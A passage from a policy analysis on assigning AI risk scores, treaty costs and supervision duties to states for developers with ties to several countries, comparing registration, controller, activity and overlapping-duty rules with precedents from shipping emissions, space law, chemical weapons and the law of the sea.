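A plain headcount would still be a bad estimate, because researchers cannot train large models without chips. The simplest way to include both is to multiply them, for example

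C(s) = √(L(s) × K(s))

where C(s) is the capacity of state s, L(s) is the number of qualified researchers who work there and K(s) is the computing power available to them, in some agreed unit. A state with 400 researchers and 100 units of computing power has a capacity of 200. If half the researchers leave, capacity falls to about 141, or by 29 percent. With no computing power it is zero, however many researchers the state has. The square root gives people and chips equal importance, which is an assumption, and no evidence from the migration studies would settle the right weights.

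Even this metric would count some work twice, because researchers would raise their state's capacity score one year and their finished model would raise the state's risk score the next. If both scores set the state's share of the costs, it would pay twice for the same team. The parties could accept the double counting if the scores had separate uses. The capacity score could set how many inspectors a state must prepare and how often it must report, while the risk score from its models set its share of the costs.

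### Would the metric reward exit bans?

A state that has to answer for researchers after they leave has a reason to stop them from leaving, and how strong that reason is depends on the rule.

If the treaty charged states specifically for emigrants, a state could reduce its charge by banning exit. Under a citizenship rule, an exit ban would not change the charge, because China would answer for the researcher's 0.2 points whether she worked in Beijing or California. But China would benefit from her work in Beijing and could supervise it, whereas in California it would answer for a model that belonged to an American company and that Chinese inspectors could not see. A training rule would put the state that educated her in the same position.

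The workplace rule has the opposite effect. When the researcher leaves Beijing, China's score falls by her points, so a ban on leaving keeps the score higher than it would otherwise be.

One could answer that a fraction of a treaty point is too small a charge to make governments restrict travel. China introduced its travel approvals when there was no treaty, apparently to protect technology, and a leading engineer is probably worth far more to the country than any charge for her. For the same reason, the workplace rule would probably not persuade Beijing to let its best people go.

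But a small incentive can still matter if it gives a government a better excuse to stop researchers from leaving. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, gives everyone the right to leave any country but allows restrictions necessary for national security. An official who could point to a treaty charge for every emigrant would have a new argument that a ban on leaving was necessary. The parties could remove that argument by ending the home state's charge on the day a researcher starts work abroad.

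Exit controls may also drive away people whom a metric would not yet count. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. A student who leaves at 22 is not on any list of strategic talent, but may lead a research team abroad ten years later.

### Charging by origin

A metric based on citizenship or birthplace would also encourage discrimination, even if nobody intended it. Under the deemed-export rule, a laboratory may need a licence to show its work to a Chinese engineer but not to an equally good British one, which makes hiring the British engineer cheaper and quicker.

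A citizenship rule in a treaty would affect employers differently, because the host state would not answer for foreign researchers and its officials might even prefer them. The home state would have a reason to watch its citizens abroad and to influence their work. A government that can require permission for a researcher's spouse or child to travel has a powerful way to exert that influence. Host governments might then treat these researchers as security risks, whatever the researchers wanted.

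Supporters of an origin-based metric can reply that it requires only totals. A developer could report that 60 of its researchers were Chinese citizens without naming them, and universities already publish similar figures about their students. Reporting only totals would protect researchers' privacy fairly well in a large laboratory, but hardly at all in one with three foreign employees. The home state would also still have an interest in those 60 people.

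Verification would make the problem worse. A government that suspected another of underreporting would have to guess the origins of named researchers. The first MacroPolo study of conference authors picked out people with Chinese surnames, which was a reasonable shortcut for a small research project. Using that method to calculate treaty duties would count Americans and Singaporeans of Chinese ancestry as Chinese.

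The workplace rule avoids most of this because an inspector only needs to count the researchers who work in a building. It carries its own risk of discrimination, since a state that pays more for each additional researcher might start by refusing visas to foreigners. But the state would pay the same for a local recruit, so the rule itself gives no reason to prefer one nationality.

### Bhagwati's tax

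Economists have considered a related problem in which the state of origin loses. Poor countries paid to educate doctors and engineers, then lost their work and their taxes when they moved to rich countries. In the early 1970s Jagdish Bhagwati, an Indian-born economist working in the United States, proposed that rich countries collect an extra tax on the incomes of these skilled emigrants for a limited number of years. The money would go to developing countries, possibly through the United Nations.

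In one version, the rate was 10 percent for ten years. If the researcher in the example took a job in California with a taxable income of $300,000, she would pay an extra $30,000 a year, or $300,000 over the decade. The United States would collect this tax along with her other taxes and pass it on.

This is a useful precedent for accounting across borders because it separates the right to move from the question of who owes what. The researcher can leave without permission. The host state collects what she owes because it has her payroll records, and the obligation ends on a known date. The Soviet Union took a much harsher approach in 1972, when it demanded that educated emigrants repay the cost of their studies before they could leave. Most of those affected were Jews who wanted to move to Israel.

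No country has adopted Bhagwati's tax in its original form. A host state would have to tax immigrants more heavily than other residents with the same income, which looks like discrimination, and it would be collecting the money for other countries. Bhagwati later favoured letting countries tax their own citizens abroad, as the United States does.

The payment in Bhagwati's proposal also runs in the opposite direction. He wanted to compensate a state for losing someone it had educated, whereas a risk metric based on origin or training would charge that state even though it had already lost the researcher.

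The two could be consistent if they measured different things. Bhagwati was concerned with the loss to the people left behind. AI risk may fall on everyone, and a state's loss of a valuable researcher does not make her next model safer. But if the treaty assigns costs according to who benefits, the state that employs her should pay, as Bhagwati's reasoning also suggests.

Bhagwati's principle is awkward for supporters of the training rule in the case of the researcher in Beijing. American institutions helped pay for her doctorate, and China benefits from it. If the principle applied to rich and poor countries alike, China would owe the United States compensation for her education, yet the training rule would make the United States answer for her work in China.

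## How do other fields divide activities that touch several states?

A researcher's training is hard to split between two states, but diplomats have faced similar problems with ships, aircraft, satellites and chemical weapons. In climate talks, they tried to divide an activity so that each state would be responsible for part of it, while in space law and arms control they gave several states a duty over the whole activity.

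### Eight ways to divide a ship's emissions

A ship can have ties to more countries than most AI developers do. In a paper on shipping and aviation, the secretariat of the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC, 1996) described ships whose owner, shareholders, registration and manager are all in different countries, with a crew hired through yet another. The customer paying for the voyage may be in another country still.

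Each state normally reports the greenhouse gases released on its own territory, but ships and aircraft burn much of their fuel over the high seas. International shipping and international aviation each produced about 2 percent of the world's carbon dioxide in 1990. The UN climate convention's scientific advisory body asked for ways to assign these emissions to states, and the secretariat offered eight. The last column of the table below adds the nearest equivalent for an AI developer.

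| Who gets the emissions | An objection in the case of shipping | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No state | The shipping agency that might take over is not a party to the convention | An international account for developers with ties to several states |
| 2. All states, in proportion to their other emissions | It may distort the totals of landlocked states and small states with large ports | Spreading those developers' scores over all states in proportion to their other developers |
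| 3. The state where the fuel is sold | Ships can refuel elsewhere to avoid a tax | The state where a developer rents computing power |
| 4. The state of the carrier, of the ship's registration or of its operator | Registration states often have little to do with operations | The state of headquarters or registration |
| 5. The states at either end of the ship's voyage | Ships that make many short stops are complicated to count | The states of the laboratory and the data centre |
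| 6. The states at either end of the cargo's or passenger's journey | Nobody collects the data | The states of the laboratory and the users |
| 7. The state of the cargo's owner or the passenger | Cargo can change owners on the way | The users' states |
| 8. The state in whose waters or airspace the fuel burns | It leaves out the high seas | The state where the chips run |

The secretariat thought that only one version of the fourth option, the nationality of the shipping company, gave governments much chance of reducing emissions through national policy. But it pointed out that Greek and Norwegian ships rarely visit Greece or Norway, because they carry goods between other countries. The carrier's state may therefore be the best choice for regulating emissions but a poor guide to who benefits from the shipping. The same may be true of the state where an AI developer has its headquarters.

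The secretariat marked options 5 to 8 as less practical. According to the UNFCCC (1996) report on the advisory body's December session, the governments kept options 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for further work. They dropped the proportional option, although the secretariat had not marked it as less practical.

Some of these objections would be weaker for AI. The secretariat counted about 82,000 ships, each making many voyages, while a treaty on advanced AI might cover a few dozen developers, so officials could collect far more detail about each developer. The eighth option failed because so much fuel burns outside any state's territory. Almost every data centre is inside some state, so officials could assign hardware by location without leaving much out.

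### Why did the states never agree?

The table gives the secretariat's figures for each country's share of the world's cargo fleet, by carrying capacity, and of the fuel oil supplied to international shipping.

| Country | Fleet by registration, 1995 | Fleet by ownership, 1992 | Fuel oil supplied, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 15.0% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Liberia | 13.5% | Not listed | Not listed |
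| Greece | 7.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| United States | 2.3% | 8.7% | 21.0% |
| Netherlands | Not listed | Not listed | 12.3% |

The secretariat listed only the main countries, so any share missing from its list was probably about 1 percent or less. Carrying capacity is a rough guide to emissions, and the years differ slightly, but neither problem could explain differences this large. The American share is nine times larger by fuel sales than by registration. The Netherlands has a very small share unless emissions are assigned by fuel sales, because ships refuel in its ports. On the secretariat's estimates for 1992, a fuel-sales rule would have assigned the Netherlands 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from shipping and the United Kingdom 7.5 million.

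In *Left on the High Seas*, a report for the environmental group WWF, Faber and Rensma (2008) blame the deadlock mainly on conflicting principles in climate law and shipping law. The climate negotiators wanted binding limits for richer states only, while the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, normally applies the same rules to every ship. If only ships registered in richer states had to cut emissions, owners could register them in other states. Faber and Rensma add that the climate negotiators were discussing who should take responsibility for emissions while the shipping and aviation agencies discussed how to reduce them, with little coordination. A government had little reason to accept a share of emissions before it knew how it could reduce them.

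The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 referred the problem to the IMO and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Article 2.2 requires the richer states to work through these bodies to limit the emissions. States still calculate the emissions, but according to UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*, they report them separately from their national totals, so the national limits did not apply to them.

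At first, negotiators kept trying to agree on how to allocate emissions from international ships and aircraft among states. In a submission reproduced in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*, the European Union wanted a reasonable choice of options ready by 2005. It was willing to consider different rules for ships and aircraft, or no allocation at all. But UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA*, a record of the advisory body's sessions, shows repeated postponements. In November 2025, thirty years after the first discussion, governments postponed the issue again, to June 2026.

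Shipping emissions almost doubled between 1990 and 2005, while global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 28 percent, according to Faber and Rensma. Trade was growing quickly, so an agreed allocation of shipping emissions among states might not have prevented much of the increase.

The agencies avoided the question of national shares, but they still had to agree on rules. At the IMO, governments approved a draft fuel standard and emissions price in April 2025. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that a December 2026 session ended without adopting them, as the United States, Saudi Arabia and several others opposed mandatory carbon pricing. Governments will instead negotiate a new text, which *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026) describes as weaker.

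ICAO's members got further in 2016, agreeing on a scheme that makes airlines offset some of the growth in their emissions. Each airline reports to the state that registered its three-letter flight code. If it has no code, it reports to the state that issued its operating certificate, and if it has no certificate either, to the state where the company is registered. But a flight counts towards offsetting only if the countries at both ends of the route take part. An AI treaty could likewise use an ordered list of ties to decide which state collects a developer's reports, and a separate rule to decide which state's total includes the developer's score.

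Leaving cross-border AI developers out of every state's total would be much more damaging than leaving out ships was in 1997. Google DeepMind alone might account for a large part of the world's AI risk, whereas shipping produced about 2 percent of emissions. A developer could also remove itself from its home state's total by opening a laboratory abroad. No existing agency has experience writing technical rules for the whole AI industry, as the IMO had for shipping.

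Faber and Rensma suggest avoiding the allocation problem by charging every ship the same price and favouring poorer countries when spending the revenue. Negotiators then have to divide the money, but do not have to decide which state each ship belongs to. The same approach could work for a charge on large AI training runs, though somebody would still need the power to collect it.

### Moving investments out of the Cayman Islands

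Economists have shown how much national totals depend on the rule for assigning companies to countries. Official statistics normally assign an investment in shares or bonds to the country where the issuing company is registered. By that rule, foreigners held $3.9 trillion of Cayman Islands securities in 2017, though the islands' yearly output was about $5 billion.

Coppola, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows*, reassigned investments in tax havens to the country of the issuer's ultimate parent. They first combined seven commercial databases to link the issuers of 26 million stocks and bonds to their parents, using set rules where the databases disagreed. They then used the holdings of 61,000 investment funds to calculate what share of each investor country's holdings in a tax haven was issued by companies with parents in each other country. Finally,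 they applied these shares to the official totals.

In symbols, the corrected American investment in country k is

N(k) = Σᵢ R(i) × ω(i, k)

where R(i) is the official American investment in country i, and ω(i, k) is the share of it that belongs to parents from country k. The shares for each country i add up to 1, as the values of w do under fractional attribution. Official statistics recorded $80 billion of American investment in Cayman corporate bonds, for example. Coppola and colleagues found that 33 percent of such holdings belonged to Chinese groups and 20.1 percent to Brazilian ones, so about $26 billion moves to China and $16 billion to Brazil. Another 13.3 percent, about $11 billion, returns to the United States, because Americans had bought the bonds of American groups through the islands.

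They also tried dividing each company among the countries where it makes sales. The table shows American shareholdings in 2017 under all three rules, in billions of dollars.

| Country credited with the shares | Issuer's registration | Parent's country, for issuers in tax havens | Location of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 547 | 0 | 5 |
| Ireland | 385 | 71 | 74 |
| China | 154 | 696 | 1,844 |
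| United Kingdom | 1,019 | 1,146 | 871 |
| United States | 19,530 | 20,230 | 14,650 |
| All countries | 27,382 | 27,382 | 27,382 |

China's figure is twelve times larger by sales than by registration, although no shares have been traded and the world total is the same. Most of China's increase under the parent rule comes from internet groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have offshore parents.

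Coppola and colleagues recommend using the parent company's country for questions about corporate control and the location of sales for questions about an investor's exposure to a foreign economy.

The method would carry over fairly well, since officials could trace the parents of a few dozen AI developers more carefully than economists can trace millions of securities. But deciding which countries count as tax havens requires judgement. Coppola and colleagues started from a published list, added the Netherlands and removed Switzerland. Governments negotiating a treaty would argue over every name on such a list. Coppola and colleagues also found many companies in Singapore and Ireland that really operate there, so a Singaporean address alone would not show whether an AI start-up had moved its business or just its registration.

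Longer chains of ownership cause further problems. *Global Financial Chains* models money that passes through several countries on its way to an investment, and finds that the method recovers the true totals only under certain conditions. Shares are also easy to add up because they have market prices, while the risk scores of two AI developers may be harder to add, for instance if both developers could cause the same catastrophe.

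### Carbon from foreign subsidiaries

Researchers have made a similar calculation for greenhouse gases, moving the emissions of foreign-owned companies from the country where they operate to the countries that invested in them. They use tables that record what each industry in 60 regions buys from every other, with domestic and foreign-owned companies listed separately. From these they trace the carbon dioxide released along the foreign-owned companies' supply chains and divide it among the investing countries according to each country's share of the foreign investment in that industry. If American companies hold 30 percent of the foreign investment in China's chemical industry, the researchers assign the United States 30 percent of the carbon dioxide linked to the industry's foreign-owned companies.

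In 2016 these supply chains produced about 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 18.7 percent of the global total. Foreign-owned companies in mainland China accounted for 1,585 million tonnes, and mainland China's own investments abroad for only about 200 million. An investor rule would therefore move a lot of carbon out of China's total. López, Cadarso and colleagues (2019) estimate in *The carbon footprint of the U.S. multinationals’ foreign affiliates* that the foreign subsidiaries of American companies would together rank as the world's twelfth-largest emitter.

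One weakness of this approach is that it traces investment only to the immediate investor, not to the ultimate parent. Hong Kong appears as the source of 1,075 million tonnes, of which 857 million are in mainland China, because more than 60 percent of foreign investment in the mainland passed through Hong Kong. In the example of Summit, Bridge and Lab, this approach would assign Lab to state B, where Bridge is registered.

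The calculation also assumes that all foreign-owned companies in an industry pollute equally per unit of output. That assumption may be tolerable for chemical plants, but it would be useless for AI, where one foreign-owned company in London trains frontier models and another sells advertising. Officials would have to score each developer separately before dividing the risk among states.

### Several states behind one rocket

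Space law's founding treaty, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, makes each party responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. Article VI, which sets out this rule, also requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". An AI treaty would need a special undertaking of this kind.

The treaty doesn't define "national activities" or "appropriate", and states have filled the gap with overlapping laws. The United States requires a licence for launches from its territory and for launches abroad by American citizens and companies. Rocket Lab, which is based in California, launches many of its rockets from New Zealand and needs approval from both governments. This is inconvenient for the company, but it means neither state can assume that the other is solely responsible.

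The 1972 Liability Convention makes the "launching State" liable for damage caused by a space object. This means any state that launches the object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. Launching states must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was at fault. For damage elsewhere, such as from a collision in orbit, they pay only if they or people for whom they are responsible were at fault.

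If several states launch an object together, they are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can demand the full amount from any of them. Suppose state A's space agency launches a satellite for state D's government from a site in state C, and debris does $90 million of damage in another country. A, C and D have agreed to split any such bill 50:20:30. The victim can claim all $90 million from C, which can then recover $45 million from A and $27 million from D. If D never pays, C bears that $27 million loss.

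This arrangement combines overlapping duties with fractional attribution. The states divide the cost among themselves, but this cannot reduce what the victim receives. For a model trained by Lab in a rented data centre, states A, C and D could each be fully responsible to the rest of the world and settle their shares privately. Bridge's state, B, would not be responsible unless the treaty also counted ownership.

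A satellite's launching state also stays the same when the satellite is sold. When a Dutch company took over satellites already in orbit from the international organisation Intelsat, the Netherlands told the United Nations that it was not the satellites' launching state, but accepted responsibility for their operation under Article VI. Under a similar rule, China would have remained answerable for the first version of Manus after the company moved to Singapore, while Singapore would have supervised the company's later work.

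A rocket launch, however, is a single public event at a known place, whereas a developer may train a model in several stages and copy it many times. The law is also unsettled on whether a private company's purchase of a launch makes its home state a launching state, which matters here because most AI developers are private.

There is also little practice to learn from. In the best-known claim, Canada asked the Soviet Union for about 6 million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over its territory in 1978, and settled for 3 million. The Soviet Union was the only launching state, so the case did not test the rules on sharing liability. Compensation would be of little use after an AI catastrophe that left no one able to pay or claim it, so for the worst risks the duty to authorise and supervise matters far more than liability.

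### Everyone on the territory, and citizens abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives states overlapping duties to prevent harm. Under Article VII, each party must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, to do what the convention prohibits states from doing. It may not permit such activity in any place it controls. Its criminal law must also cover its own citizens wherever they are. A French chemist who makes nerve gas in Brazil therefore commits a crime under both French and Brazilian law, and the two governments must give each other legal assistance.

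The convention requires a party to apply its criminal law to the conduct of "natural persons" (human beings) in other countries, but not to that of companies, so the drafters never had to decide which companies belonged to which state. The convention narrows this gap by also forbidding anyone to assist, encourage or induce a prohibited activity. If an AI treaty copied these rules and Summit's managers in state A ordered Lab to carry out a banned training run in state C, C would have to stop Lab and A would have to prosecute the managers for giving the order.

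The convention also sets financial contributions separately from these duties. Each party pays to destroy its own chemical weapons, but the parties share most of the inspecting organisation's running costs according to the UN's scale of contributions, which depends largely on national income. Nobody therefore has to divide a multinational chemical company among states to decide what each state owes. An AI treaty could share costs this way, but a state with a large AI industry would then pay no more than an equally rich state without one, which a proportional treaty is meant to avoid.

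Article VII works smoothly because every party forbids the same things, so a person can obey all of their bans at once. Rules that require action are harder to combine. If the United States ordered a developer to hand its model weights to American inspectors while China forbade their export, the developer could not obey both. AI also has no counterpart to the convention's lists of chemicals, which let a prosecutor prove an offence by testing a sample. The parties to an AI treaty would have to define a forbidden training run by its size, its methods or the resulting model's abilities, and revise the definition as developers found ways to do more with less computing power.

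### What is a "genuine link" to a ship?

The law of the sea relies mainly on the flag state, where the ship is registered. Since 1958, treaties have required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, partly because owners were registering ships in countries with low taxes and light rules. Article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea repeats the requirement but does not define the term. Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters.

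Courts have been reluctant to disqualify a ship's registration for lack of a genuine link. The first important dispute concerned the safety committee of the IMO's predecessor, whose founding treaty reserved at least eight seats for the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the members passed over Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of their ships. In a 1960 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to five that registered tonnage decided the ranking, and considered it unnecessary to examine the genuine link. An AI treaty that gave duties to the states with "the largest AI developers" without defining the phrase could likewise leave a court to decide which states qualify.

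The *Saiga* case of 1999 went further. The *Saiga* was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but its owner was in Cyprus, its manager in Scotland and its charterer in Switzerland, and its officers and crew were Ukrainian. Guinea seized the ship in 1997 and argued that it had no genuine link to Saint Vincent. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea disagreed. It held that the genuine-link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, not to let other states challenge the validity of a registration. In the *Virginia G* case of 2014, the tribunal confirmed that a genuine link is not a precondition for registering a ship, but that a state must exercise effective control over any ship it registers.

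In 1986, governments tried to tighten the link between ships and their flag states through a convention that would have required those states to involve their own nationals in owning or crewing the ships. Too few states joined for it to come into force.

If the courts' reading were applied to AI, a state that chose to register a developer would have a duty to supervise it, and would be in breach if it could not. Officials would not have to settle the usual question of whether the developer's ties to, for example, the Cayman Islands were strong enough. This might discourage states from registering developers they cannot supervise, but shipping gives little reason for optimism. A state that sees a badly supervised ship may report it to the flag state, which must investigate, but the reporting state cannot take over the registration.

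The tribunal in *Saiga* also treated the ship, its cargo and everyone aboard, regardless of nationality, as a single unit belonging to the flag state. This is practical for a ship because its people and equipment travel together. An AI developer may have its researchers in London, its chips in Texas and copies of its models in a dozen countries, so no single state's officials can physically inspect all of it.

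Port inspections make up for some of the flag states' weakness. Under regional agreements, beginning with one signed in Paris in 1982, officials check foreign ships in their harbours and can detain unsafe ones until the owners repair them. The flag state keeps its duties, but a trading ship must keep calling at other states' ports. States that host large data centres could play a similar role by refusing to let unsupervised developers train models there. They would have fewer opportunities to intervene than port states, though, because a developer needs a large data centre to train a model but can then move copies across borders without any official seeing them.

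## What rule could an AI treaty use for developers tied to several states?

Most proposals for an AI treaty make each state regulate what happens on its own territory. That works for a data centre, which is in one place. What the proposals require is less clear when a developer's managers, owners and machines are in different states.

### Whom do existing proposals bind?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) made an early proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. To earn a certificate, a state would have to license training runs above a set size (10²⁴ operations, for example), the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A data centre could not provide computing power to an unlicensed company. Certified states would ban imports of products that rely on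 AI from uncertified states.

The import ban is territorial because it depends on where training takes place. Other parts of the scheme refer to companies. States regulate "domestic firms", the "home state" punishes violations, and the organisation can monitor a company at the request of the state with jurisdiction over it. In the example of Summit, Bridge and Lab, these phrases leave open whether Lab is domestic to state C, where its engineers work, or to state A, where its ultimate parent is. But Trager and colleagues describe monitoring companies in another state as extraterritorial and probably controversial, so they seem to rely mainly on territory and secondarily on nationality.

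Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts from national rules, which an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of AI safety institutes strictly oversee all AI development above a computing threshold, with the power to pause it. The size of the training run triggers this oversight, whatever the developer's nationality. If Lab's run has ties to three states, the treaty still has to specify which institute can order a pause.

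The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is closer to legal text, and it uses both kinds of tie. Each party must prevent the development of superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions", and must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Borders refer to territory, while jurisdiction could also cover companies incorporated under the party's law, or its citizens abroad. The draft's twenty definitions don't include jurisdiction.

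The vagueness of "jurisdiction" matters more for reporting than for the ban. A party must report any training run above 10²² operations before an entity within its jurisdiction starts it. If Lab rents machines in state D, states C and D might both report the run, or each might leave it to the other.

A developer could also move to a state outside the agreement. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, explains that parties need not enforce the ban on such states, but must help with, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against banned development there. If Lab moved to a non-member, A's duty to restrain Summit would depend on whether "jurisdiction" covers a parent company's business abroad.

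The same draft needs no risk metric. Only the members of its Executive Council, at first the United States and China, pay for the regular budget, and they decide between themselves how to split it. This arrangement is simple, and the two states that pay can also veto decisions. But it would be hard to extend to a treaty in which forty states pay according to their risk.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only binding treaty among the international instruments that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews. Its parties put general principles into effect through their own laws and can choose how to cover the private sector, so two parties could treat the same developer differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act, a regional law, covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established.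 If every party to a treaty copied that market-based rule, nearly every state would have a duty over every popular model. That might work for rules about how people use a model, but it would be a poor way to decide which state inspects the laboratory.

### A hundred units of risk

Suppose the world has three developers with a combined risk score of 100. Developer 1, like Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in one state and its parent company in another. Staff count toward the state where they work, because the state that trained them has no power over them now.

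| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Registered and run in | A | C | D |
| Controlled from | B | D | D |
| Research staff | 60% in A, 40% in B | 50% in C, 50% in D | All in D |
| Hardware | 10% in A, 90% in B | All in C | All in D |

Under a registration rule, A gets Developer 1's 60 units, C gets Developer 2's 30 and D gets Developer 3's 10. Under an ultimate-controller rule, B gets Developer 1's 60 units, and D gets the 40 from Developers 2 and 3.

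An activity rule divides each developer by where its people and machines are:

w(i, s) = α × staff share + (1 − α) × hardware share

Here α is the weight given to staff, between 0 and 1. If staff and hardware count equally, α is 0.5. State A's share of Developer 1 is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, or 21 units, and B gets the other 39. State C's share of Developer 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, or 22.5 units. D gets the remaining 7.5 units, plus 10 units for Developer 3.

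With overlapping duties, every state that has one of these ties to a developer is responsible for the whole developer. A and B are each responsible for 60 units, C for 30, and D for 40 (30 + 10).

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Ultimate controller | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Activity, staff weight one half | 21 | 39 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 100 |
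| Activity, staff weight one quarter | 13.5 | 46.5 | 26.25 | 13.75 | 100 |
| Overlapping duties | 60 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 190 |

Cutting the staff weight to 0.25 lowers A's share of Developer 1 to 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225, or 13.5 units. A's total falls by more than a third, although nobody has moved. With a staff weight of α, A's total is 6 + 30α, B's is 54 − 30α, C's is 30 − 15α and D's is 10 + 15α. If states want small totals, A and D would therefore argue for a low staff weight, and B and C for a high one.

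### Six criteria

| | Registration | Ultimate controller | Activity | Overlapping duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every developer | Only if the registration state joins | Only if a controller exists and its state joins | In part, if some of the host states join | Yes, if any tied state joins |
| Avoids double counting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matches power to regulate | Poorly | In part | In part | Well |
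| Verifiability | Easy | Often hard | Laborious | Fairly easy |
| Stability after restructuring | Poor | Poor if the owner sells | Fairly good | Good |
| Acceptability to rivals | Doubtful | Doubtful | A possible compromise | Good for supervision, poor for costs |

Under the registration, controller and activity rules, no member answers for the units assigned to a state that stays outside the treaty. Without B, for example, the members would answer for all 100 units under the registration rule, 61 under the activity rule and only 40 under the controller rule. Under overlapping duties, a developer goes uncovered only when every state tied to it stays out. The members would lose Developer 3's 10 units if D alone stayed out, but they would still answer for all 100 if any other single state did.

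The treaty also needs a common definition of the developers it covers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that seventeen of the twenty define general-purpose AI, but only the European Union and South Korea combine the definition with a numerical threshold. If the parties kept their own definitions, Developer 2 might count as a developer in C but not in D.

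Overlapping duties would distort a budget, even if officials scaled the 190 units back to 100 percent. Developer 3 causes 10 percent of the risk but would account for 10/190, or about 5 percent, of the bill. Developers with ties to two states would account for the other 95 percent, so states would have a financial reason to discourage companies from working across borders.

The registration rule works badly for Developer 1 when judged by power to regulate, because State A can license the laboratory and question its managers, but nine tenths of the machines are in State B. The controller rule works badly for Developer 2, because State D can give orders to the owner but cannot enter a data centre in State C. The activity rule recognises all four states, but its fractions don't measure their power to regulate. State C has only three quarters of Developer 2's score, although it can switch off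 all of the developer's machines.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes criteria for deciding when a treaty should relax its limits on training, and notes that verifiability generally trades off against accuracy. The same tradeoff applies to assigning developers to states. Anyone can look up where a developer is registered, but this reveals little about where the risk comes from. The activity rule is closer to the source of the risk, but it requires headcounts and hardware records. Overlapping duties require less information, because officials only have to establish that Developer 1 has a laboratory in A, not how many people work there.

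Officials' errors can also misplace more units under the controller rule than under the activity rule. If officials misread the ownership of Developer 1, they assign 60 units to the wrong state under the controller rule, whereas overstating A's share of its staff by 10 percentage points misplaces 60 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3 units under the activity rule.

Suppose Developer 1 moves its registration and top managers from A to C but leaves its researchers and chips in place. The registration totals for A, B, C and D change from 60, 0, 30 and 10 to 0, 0, 90 and 10, while the activity totals barely change. If the parent company in B instead sells Developer 1 to an owner in D, the controller rule gives D all 100 units. Under overlapping duties, a new state may gain a duty in either case, but A and B keep theirs as long as the staff and machines stay.

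The activity rule is less stable for developers that rent their hardware, because they can move a training run to another cloud company's data centre without building anything. Officials could reduce this problem by averaging chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) over the past year instead of counting chips on one day.

Rival states will mostly judge a rule by how much risk it assigns them. If the four states want the smallest possible totals, A and C prefer the controller rule, and B and D prefer registration. No state ranks the activity rule first or last, and this holds for almost any staff weight. That makes it a plausible compromise in the example, although a state that hosts data centres for foreign developers but has no developers of its own would object, because the other two rules would assign it no risk.

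Some states may even want a larger share of the risk if it brings influence. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. If votes followed the risk metric, B might accept its 39 units more willingly, but the treaty would then give the most votes to the states with the most risk, which would be awkward to defend to the other states.

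### Shares for money, full duties for supervision

No rule does well on all six criteria, but the activity rule and overlapping duties have different weaknesses. A treaty could therefore use activity shares to divide costs and overlapping duties to assign supervision. Space law and the chemical weapons treaty already separate the duty to prevent harm from the question of who pays.

Suppose inspections cost $200 million a year. If staff and hardware count equally, A pays $42 million, B $78 million, C $45 million and D $35 million. These payments don't affect who must supervise. A and B are both fully responsible for Developer 1, and neither can excuse a failure by blaming the other.

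State A would license the laboratory on its territory and inspect its offices. State B would do the same for the staff who work on its own territory, register the hardware and require the parent company to enforce the treaty's limits throughout the group. Under the licensing rules of Trager and colleagues, a data centre in B would have to turn Developer 1 away if A had refused it a licence.

If several states each have full duties over a developer, they could give it contradictory orders. A simple rule would be that a pause ordered by one state applies everywhere until the states agree or a tribunal decides. But a state could then stop a rival's training run for commercial reasons while losing little itself. The treaty could limit this by making such pauses expire. Scher and colleagues similarly let their technical body change the limits on training immediately in an emergency, for thirty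 days, after which the Executive Council must approve the change.

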